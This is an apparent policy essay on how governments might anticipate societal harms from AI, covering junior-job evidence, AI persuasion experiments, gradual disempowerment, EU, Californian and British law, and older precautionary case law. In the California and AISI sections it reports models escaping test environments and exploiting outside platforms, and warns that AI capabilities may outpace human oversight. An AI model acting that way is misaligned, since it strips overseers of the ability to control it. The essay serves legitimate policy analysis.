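The timing helps the case of economists who attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Deming also thinks the effects of remote work and AI may be connected. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate tasks in a form that machines can read. If so, some of the effect that economists attribute to remote work may be an early stage of AI's effect.

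Jobs exposed to AI but tied to a workplace, such as bank teller or receptionist, allow a better test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among jobs that people can't do from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a falling share of young hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements instead of payroll records. Remote work probably explains part of the decline, but these tests make it unlikely to explain all of it.

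Fairlie and Wu checked unemployment figures from the American government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026 and found no sign of the decline. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026. According to the Greek news site Reporter, the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3 per cent, higher than a year earlier but within its normal range.

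This is good evidence against a sudden collapse. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. The evidence against a modest rise is weaker, because by the formula above, researchers would need about 11,500 graduates from each summer to reliably detect an increase from 7.3 to 8.3 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the same household survey very noisy for narrow groups of young workers.

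The unemployment rate can also miss the harm, because someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) therefore measures exposure to AI by college subject, using the occupations that each subject's graduates usually enter. The Census Bureau's summary of the paper reports that among graduates of the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A 5-point fall in employment is hard to reconcile with flat unemployment unless many of those graduates stopped looking for work or the two sources cover different people. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, economists with millions of records can show that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations, but they cannot yet say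 how much of this AI has caused.

### Persuasion

Experiments avoid most of these delays. Researchers decide who talks to the AI, so they don't have to wait for people to adopt it, and random assignment gives them the comparison group that everyday life lacks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

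The AI moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to canvassers.

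The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

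An effect of this kind on individuals may be much smaller across a society. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in twenty to have such a conversation months before an election. If 1.9 points of the effect remain, the average attitude across the electorate moves by less than 0.1 point. If the opposing campaign uses the same model on the same voters, the two effects may cancel out. Reaching one voter in twenty may also be hard, since a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and the participants were paid volunteers. Some voters would otherwise have heard from a canvasser or read a leaflet, so the AI's net contribution is smaller than a comparison with no persuasion suggests. Attitudes can also shift without changing how people vote.

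The effect on a society could also be larger than the experiments suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. They also point out that a company whose model serves both sides could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for. The experiments give strong evidence that AI can persuade, but its effect on an election also depends on factors the experiments held fixed, such as how many voters have these conversations and how often.

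### Gradual disempowerment

Researchers can count jobs and survey attitudes, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a possible harm that has no agreed measure. The paper argues that step-by-step improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the systems that run society until the loss becomes an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The ordinary incentives of companies and governments could be enough to cause this, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine.

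A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came instead from companies that employed hardly anyone, that reason would weaken, even if elections continued as before.

It is hard to say what a statistics office should count. It could track the share of national income that goes to wages, but that share also changes with trade, taxes and union strength. It could count how often officials approve an AI's draft without changes, but a high count might only mean that the drafts are good. Kulveit and colleagues include more research and data collection among their proposed remedies.

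Parts of the scenario are easier to test than the whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks one version into steps: AI becomes capable, people use it widely, it displaces workers from economically valuable jobs, and people can no longer afford basic needs. Economists can measure the displacement, and the payroll study is an early attempt to do so. But even a large loss of entry-level jobs would not show that the later steps must follow.

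*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism behind this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Its main objection is that such accounts rely on the assumption, stated or unstated, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Progress might stall for technical reasons, or voters who had lost their jobs might force governments to slow it down while those voters still had the power to do so. The objection is strongest against the prediction of a catastrophe, which requires the loss of influence to continue to the end. It is weaker against the claim that people could lose some influence, since that could happen even if progress later stopped.

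### How to read missing data

Slow adoption, thinly spread effects and the other causes of delay explain why evidence of a real harm may be missing. They don't show that the harm is real, because the evidence would also be missing if there were no harm.

How much an official should learn from a null result depends on the study's power. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is raising unemployment among graduates by a certain amount, and a study with 80 per cent power to detect that increase finds no significant effect at the 5 per cent level. By Bayes' rule, she should lower her estimate to about 8 per cent. If the study had only 10 per cent power, she should lower it only to about 29 per cent, though she has no reason to raise it in either case.

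Someone can claim every year that it is too early for a harm to show up in the data. The claim becomes testable if they also say what should appear and by when. This is fairly easy for job losses among new graduates. If AI is replacing them and its use keeps spreading, their unemployment should rise over the next few summers compared with that of older graduates. It is much harder for gradual disempowerment, because without an agreed measure nobody can say which figures would count against it.

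## What AI laws and governments now require authorities to anticipate

Officials who want to study a harm before it shows up in statistics need legal authority to demand information from developers, and stronger authority to stop a release. European Union law provides both. California requires developers to report certain dangers and is considering a power to shut models down, while Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. The three also differ in which harms officials must consider and how much evidence they need before acting.

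### The European Union

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

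Because of the words "reasonably foreseeable", an effect can count before anyone has observed it. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but lawyers generally use it for what a competent person in the same position would expect. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble gives examples including harm to democratic processes and economic security. It doesn't mention employment, but a loss of junior jobs could arguably qualify, because economists have described how it would happen, payroll records offer some support for their account, and the definition has no single-incident condition like the one that excluded the 40,000 dismissed clerks.

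The condition about high-impact capabilities is harder to meet. If fifty million teenagers come to depend on a chatbot of modest ability, the harm does not come from frontier capabilities. The Commission can still use Article 51 to designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones, and an annex requires it to consider the number of registered users. But it would have to explain why the harm fits a definition based on capability.

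Developers have the first duty to anticipate risks. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", so the developer cannot wait for a risk to become probable before assessing it. The EU's Code of Practice offers one way to comply, although its list of specified risks does not include risks to employment.

The January 2024 decision that founded the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, also gives the Office the task of monitoring "the emergence of unforeseen risks" from general-purpose models. This task fills a gap in the definition of systemic risk, which includes reasonably unforeseeable effects only once they have occurred. The Office therefore has a duty to inquire, but the decision sets no deadline or method, so an outsider would struggle to prove that the Office had neglected it.

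A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a danger. The Act then gives the Commission a series of powers, each with its own condition:

| Article | What it permits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel sends the AI Office an alert | The panel has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model qualifies as one with systemic risk |
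| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | The information is necessary for assessing whether the developer complies with the Act |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model itself | The documents are insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert |
| 93 | The Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" |
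| 93 | The Commission requests that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |

The Commission can request documents without suspecting harm, as long as it states its legal basis and purpose. Before it can request measures against a systemic risk, it must have evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern, which is a lower standard than proof. A forecast backed by good experiments might meet that standard, but a scenario without any test results probably wouldn't.

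Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for risk-reduction measures, and its clause on restricting or recalling a model has no evidence test of its own. Read literally, this would let the Commission withdraw a model more easily than it could demand a new safeguard, but a court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a recall costs a developer far more than a safeguard.

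A developer that refuses any of these "requests", as the Act calls them, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

If the model from the invented case went on sale in the EU four months before the election and counted as a model with systemic risk, officials could ask whether the developer had assessed its effect on the campaign, and could demand the assessment. They wouldn't need an alert from the panel or evidence that the model had swayed voters. To keep the model out of campaign work, they would probably need a worrying result from their own evaluation, and four months is a short time to get one. The Act would help them less with the model's effect on clerical jobs. They can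 demand figures on which occupations use the model only if those figures bear on the developer's compliance, though they need no special power to survey employers.

Articles 90 to 93 set out what the panel, the Office and the Commission may do, and the Commission can decide not to act even after a well-reasoned alert. Article 112 does impose duties on the Commission. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to review the Act's list of prohibited practices and its list of high-risk uses every year. The high-risk list includes recruitment software and systems meant to influence elections. The Commission must also report on wider questions by August 2028, review the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat both every four years.

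The Commission can add a high-risk use to the list before any harm has been measured. Under Article 7, it must consider whether a use has already caused harm or has raised "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, which documented complaints can demonstrate. The yearly review is therefore the firmest duty in the Act to think about effects on work and elections. But the review concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, so the Commission can't list a general decline in hiring that happens because employers need fewer junior staff.

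The Commission's powers over general-purpose models were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so it has had only a few months to show how much suspicion it requires before acting.

### California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it would curtail innovation, according to the news organisation CalMatters. In his veto message he also complained that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he asked a group of academics for advice.

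Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no position on any particular bill in their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June, but they argue that evidence-based policy can draw on predictions as well as observed harms. They accept modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. Officials can insist on randomised trials in medicine because the underlying science is strong, but the science of testing AI is immature, so they count as evidence any systematic analysis that considers new findings and the wider context.

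Bommasani and colleagues argue that prediction can be enough, because people can know that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The example works because physicists have a well-tested theory of explosions, but economists have no comparable theory of how employers respond to AI that writes competent prose. The comparison therefore supports acting on predictions based on a tested mechanism, and gives less support to predictions such as a slow loss of personal autonomy.

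The report sorts dangers by the strength of the evidence, following the first edition of the international expert report. Scams, biased outputs and privacy violations were already well established in 2025. The evidence was unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on the labour market. Bommasani and colleagues note that some experts thought harm from this second group was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

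Jobs and biological weapons were thus in the same category of evidence, yet the report covers biological weapons and leaves out "how AI impacts labor and the future of work". The writers explain that they were following their understanding of the governor's request, so the omission is not a finding that the danger to jobs was weaker.

Where evidence of a danger is growing but inconclusive, the report mainly recommends policies that produce more evidence. Developers would disclose more about their models, outside researchers would get access to them, and a public body would collect reports of harm after release. Officials would also ask about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people already accept from older tools such as search engines. Most of these measures are ways to carry out a duty to inquire.

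The report also shows how quickly the evidence about weapons was changing. By May 2025, less than nine months after the veto, Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Newsom signed a successor law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It places most of its duties on developers, who must assess "catastrophic risk", defined as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a disaster above a set number of casualties or amount of damage. Like the EU, California requires developers to foresee risks, but only those of a sudden disaster from a single incident. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. The law exempts these assessments from public records requests, so an outside economist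 or virologist cannot check them.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis of the bill. These reports give the authority data on accidents, but they will not cover a gradual change in hiring or political opinion, because neither is an incident.

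SB 53 puts one forward-looking duty on the state itself. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, taking account of technical developments and international standards (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). In the statute, this duty mainly concerns definitions, such as which models and developers the law covers, so the department could comply without asking whether the law covers the right harms. The legislature is also free to ignore its recommendations.

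California addressed jobs separately, in an executive order issued on 21 May 2026 that directs state agencies to build a framework for responding to potential workforce disruption (Governor of California, 2026). Economists had not shown by then that AI was reducing employment overall. Unlike SB 53, the order therefore requires agencies to prepare for a societal harm that nobody has yet measured. But it binds only the agencies under the governor, and a later governor can cancel it.

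### California's 2026 recommendations

In September 2026 California Governor Newsom asked four experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws. He also ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws: SB 813, on independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards in place of the companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also gain two powers to impose restrictions.

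Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that one measure would let officials order an emergency shutdown if an AI system threatened immediate harm and the company behind it was unable or unwilling to control it. Meeting that condition would take a lot of evidence. A model that had broken out of its test environment and was attacking a hospital would qualify, but a societal risk hardly ever would. SB 1047 would already have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the state's power to order a shutdown is new.

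The other is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Here the experts went much further beyond what anyone has observed, because the case for the cap depends on a prediction about what happens when fewer people understand how a system was built. The governor's office justified the package by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Those incidents are good evidence for a shutdown power but weaker evidence for the cap, because a model can escape a test environment without being able to design a better model.

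The panel also proposed ways to get information sooner, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which could be an early sign of self-improvement. State officials might also assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories because they want to be invited back.

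Even together, these measures would give an official little power to address the hypothetical model's effect on clerks or voters, because the recommendations focus on catastrophic harm. California's rules on workers, children and deepfakes are in other laws.

The panel's recommendations were not binding when it made them. Saxena reports that Newsom had draft legislation ready in late November and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

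### Britain

Britain has one of the world's best-known AI testing institutes but no law on frontier AI for it to apply, and ministers decide what it studies. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a committee chair that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI's experiments on persuasion show that it can study risks beyond these, but no statute would require it to continue if a minister asked it to stop.

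The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The MPs praise AISI's research but write that it "is not a regulator". They find that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about incidents, or that anything will happen if AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety. In the invented case, officials who disagreed with the developer could do little except write to a minister.

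The committee lists ten gaps in British law. Several are missing powers, such as the power to access models or halt a release. The first and more basic gap is that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, so each company applies its own threshold. The committee wants the government to set these limits because the government answers to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

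According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee wants this regulator to be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks cannot be controlled. Developers of high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, and a material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment. This would partly reverse the burden of proof in the EU's Article 93, under which the Commission needs grounds for concern before it demands safeguards against a systemic risk. In Britain, the developer would have to justify confidence in a high-risk model before releasing it.

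Regulators can more easily ask for grounds for confidence about some dangers than about others. A developer can test whether its model breaks into a simulated network, but it cannot show before release that the model will leave the job market for graduates unharmed, for the same reasons that economists cannot yet show that it will harm that market. If ministers included employment among the unacceptable harms, they would have to say what evidence would satisfy them, or the regulator could block almost any useful model. None of the ten gaps concerns employment specifically, although the committee held a hearing on AI and the future of the workforce in April.

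Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, another parliamentary committee, had looked at more everyday harms. In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) summarise its September report, which covers discrimination, loss of privacy and workers who face unsubstantiated disciplinary action after AI monitoring. The committee calls for an AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam and her co-authors, who are commercial lawyers, doubt that one central body would know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Their objection also applies to any duty to anticipate societal harm, because an authority with general expertise in AI may know little about how hospitals or law firms work.

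Committees of MPs can recommend laws but cannot make them. Both reports are therefore proposals.

### The AISI letter

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs passages from a warning that AISI had sent him over the weekend. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. They said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them (quoted in Lynch and Corbett, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns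 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The business magazine Inc. Russia summarises the figures behind the warning. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. OpenAI said the AI work its average researcher directed each day was equivalent to almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

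According to AISI, even partial automation could be dangerous. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so officials may learn late what the models can do.

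These figures show that the companies' way of working is changing fast, but they are weaker evidence about whether the companies are losing control. Much of the data comes from the developers' own assessments, and a researcher can run six days' worth of AI work without using most of the results. According to Inc. Russia, De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledge the reliance on developers' assessments and list possible obstacles to progress, including shortages of computing power and training data and the models' poor grasp of ambiguous results.

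The letter is nevertheless a clear example of an authority warning about a harm that nobody has measured, though no frontier AI law required AISI to write it. Its scope also seems narrow, since the published accounts concern oversight and control of AI and do not mention the labour market or elections.

Burnham responded mostly with political commitments. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent. AISI is to draft standards, but they will be voluntary, according to Inc. Russia.

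Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would legally require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But these duties would fall on the organisations that attackers target, and the bill deals with a danger that officials can already measure. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

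### Duties, powers and promises

Announcements tend to use "oversight" for both what an authority must do and what it may do, so the difference is easy to miss.

| | The authority must | The authority may | Developers must | Proposed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Monitor unforeseen risks; review the Act at set intervals | Demand information; evaluate models; require safeguards or withdrawal | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks | – |
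| California | Recommend updates to SB 53 each year; prepare for job disruption, under an executive order | Seek civil penalties in court | Assess catastrophic risk; report incidents | State standards; emergency shutdown; cap on self-improvement |
| Britain | Nothing specific to frontier models | Make regulations under the Crime and Policing Act; test models with the developer's consent | Nothing specific to frontier models | A new regulator; the Manchester Compact; voluntary standards |

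Every entry in the table's first column is a duty to inquire or prepare. Regulators in the EU and California have a legal duty to look ahead, but none of the three places requires regulators to restrict a frontier model because they foresee harm. The EU's powers to restrict models are discretionary.

Existing duties are hard to enforce. A court could tell whether the Commission had missed a review date, but it would struggle to decide whether the AI Office had watched carefully enough for risks nobody had thought of. Employment has the weakest legal protection, because the clearest instruction to prepare for job losses is Newsom's executive order, which Becerra could cancel on his first day as governor.

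## How much evidence older law has required before acting

Nobody knows yet how courts will read the words "serious and substantiated concern" in the EU's AI Act. Judges have already settled similar disputes about how much an authority has to know before it may act and, less often, before it must act. Those cases involved antibiotics, leaded petrol, an industrial solvent and burning waste.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

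The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out when EU authorities may act on incomplete science. Officials must have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and scientists must have evaluated it as fully as they can and still be unable to determine the risk. The evaluation must show "reasonable grounds for concern", but it can rely on qualitative evidence as well as numbers.

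The guidance applies mainly to the environment and to the health of people, animals and plants. It would cover damage to teenagers' mental health from a companion chatbot, but would be hard to apply to a loss of clerical jobs. Any precaution must be proportionate, and officials must weigh its benefits and drawbacks against those of doing nothing and review it as new data arrive. The Commission wrote that decision-makers who face an unacceptable risk, scientific uncertainty and public concern have "a duty to find answers", although the answer may be a research project or no binding measure. This is close to a duty to inquire, and politicians still decide whether to impose restrictions.

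A dispute over animal feed tested these ideas in court. Farmers had long given animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. One of the drugs, virginiamycin, belongs to a class that doctors also use to treat infections in people. The Danish Veterinary Laboratory warned that bacteria in livestock could become resistant to the whole class and that the resistance could spread to people. It saw no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use those drugs, but it expected the danger to grow if they began using them.

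Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed, and the European Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition for an opinion. In July 1998 the committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance spreads from livestock, which nobody had. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats to show that resistance could reach people, but the committee replied that the study contained nothing new. In December the Council, where member states' governments vote on EU law, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

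Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, to annul the ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the test the judges applied. Authorities can act without "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real or serious, and before the harm occurs, but they cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture".

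The Court of First Instance explained this limit in a companion judgment from the same day, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). Nobody can prove scientifically that an antibiotic in feed carries no risk now or in the future, so if a bare possibility of risk were enough, an authority could ban any additive. The court therefore required a risk to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". Without such a requirement, a regulator could likewise ban any AI model.

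Pfizer lost. The Council could cite three studies supporting a link between the feed and resistance in people. Resistance is also almost irreversible once it develops, so the judges accepted that the Council could protect drugs that doctors might need later. They would have overturned its risk assessment only for a manifest error. The Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard, because the committee had no political responsibility for the decision. By the same logic, the Commission could act on a risk that the EU's scientific panel on AI had advised was small, if its reasons met that standard.

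Alpharma made bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, on which the committee had given no opinion. According to the court's press release, reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002), the judges let the Council rely on research into other antibiotics of the same class. An AI regulator might likewise judge a new model partly by experiments on its predecessors. This would be reasonable for persuasion if the new model writes at least as well as the old one, but less reasonable for a flaw in safeguards, which the developer may have fixed.

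### Leaded petrol and benzene

The US Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered yearly cuts in the lead content of petrol. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous, and cars emitted most of the lead in city air. But people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, and no study could isolate the harm from exhaust fumes. Additive makers, including the Ethyl Corporation, argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm from petrol alone.

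In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted five to four to uphold the EPA's cuts to lead in petrol. The court read "endanger" to mean a risk of harm, so the EPA did not have to wait for the harm itself. It held that action under a precautionary statute should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The risk still had to be significant, but a severe harm could justify action at a lower probability than a mild one. The court also let the EPA treat lead from petrol as an addition to the lead that people already carried.

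The fall in junior hiring also has several possible causes, and the reasoning in *Ethyl* would support acting against one of them before anyone has measured exactly how much it contributes. But the EPA knew that exhaust fumes added to the lead in people's bodies, whereas economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced junior hiring at all.

Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a rule on benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia in people who breathe a lot of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence came mostly from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so it should set the lowest limit that industry could manage.

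In the US Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens wrote that before lowering an exposure limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit and that a lower one would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a glass of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions.

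No majority joined all of Stevens's opinion. ELR's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, a case summary, records the other justices' reasons for striking down the rule. Justice Powell, for example, would also have required the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits. OSHA then estimated the risk and, in 1987, adopted the same limit of 1 part per million. Employers could therefore legally expose workers to ten times that concentration for most of a decade while OSHA assembled its case.

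Both courts required a significant risk, but not proof of harm. The EPA had judged that lead posed such a risk, while OSHA had simply assumed that any avoidable exposure was too much. A regulator would repeat OSHA's mistake if it barred chatbots from campaign work because nobody knows how much influence on voters is safe. Its case would be stronger with even a rough estimate of how many votes might change.

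American regulators also have less freedom to interpret statutes than they had in 1976. The judges in *Ethyl* deferred heavily to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency could not count on the same deference under a vaguely worded AI law.

### Burning waste in Campania

Unlike the antibiotic, lead and benzene cases, which began because an authority had acted, the case from southern Italy began because residents went to court over authorities not doing enough. For more than thirty years, according to Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025), organised criminals ran an illegal waste business in the provinces of Naples and Caserta, burying waste on farmland or burning it. The smoke gave the area, where about 2.9 million people live, the name Terra dei Fuochi ("Land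 of Fires"). The European Court of Human Rights' *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025) mentions polluted groundwater and increased rates of cancer.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, obliges states to protect life. On 30 January 2025, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Italy had breached this duty in a case about large-scale pollution. The court found a "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk" to life. Scientists could not say exactly how the pollution had affected each applicant's health, but the court held that Italy still had a duty to protect them. It gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive plan, with independent monitoring and a public source of information. Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes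 the ruling as one of the first to find such a breach over large-scale pollution.

In Campania, officials had known for decades that people were dumping and burning hazardous waste. They had a list of the affected municipalities, and doctors had recorded more cancer there. The remaining doubt was which residents the waste had made ill. A forecast that AI will gradually weaken people's influence over institutions comes with no affected district, recorded illness or expected date, so a court would be unlikely to call the risk ascertainable or imminent.

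Most societal risks also don't threaten anyone's life. A case about a chatbot with a record of encouraging suicidal users would have a better chance than a case about lost jobs, because the victims would be identifiable and the company's records might show what the chatbot told them. Even in the Campania case, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from residents' associations and people who lived outside the listed municipalities.

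### Rare catastrophes and "pure conjecture"

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under the original regulations, an agency that lacked important information had to describe the worst that could happen, but someone could always imagine something worse.

The Council on Environmental Quality (1986), the White House body that wrote the regulations, replaced the worst-case requirement with four steps. An agency had to disclose what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects using methods that scientists generally accept. It still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support, was "not based on pure conjecture" and stayed within reason.

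This rule distinguished low probability from weak evidence. Engineers may give a dam a one-in-100,000 chance of collapsing in a year and still understand well how it would collapse. The rule covered that danger. The gradual loss of human influence to AI is different because nobody has a well-founded probability for it. Agencies could not treat it as a rare catastrophe under the rule, although they could have studied the steps in that process for which evidence exists, such as job losses.

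The rule no longer exists. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) traces the rule's end to a 2024 D.C. Circuit ruling that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding regulations, and to President Trump's January 2025 order. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect on 11 April 2025, and the council made the removal final on 8 January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury reports that each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

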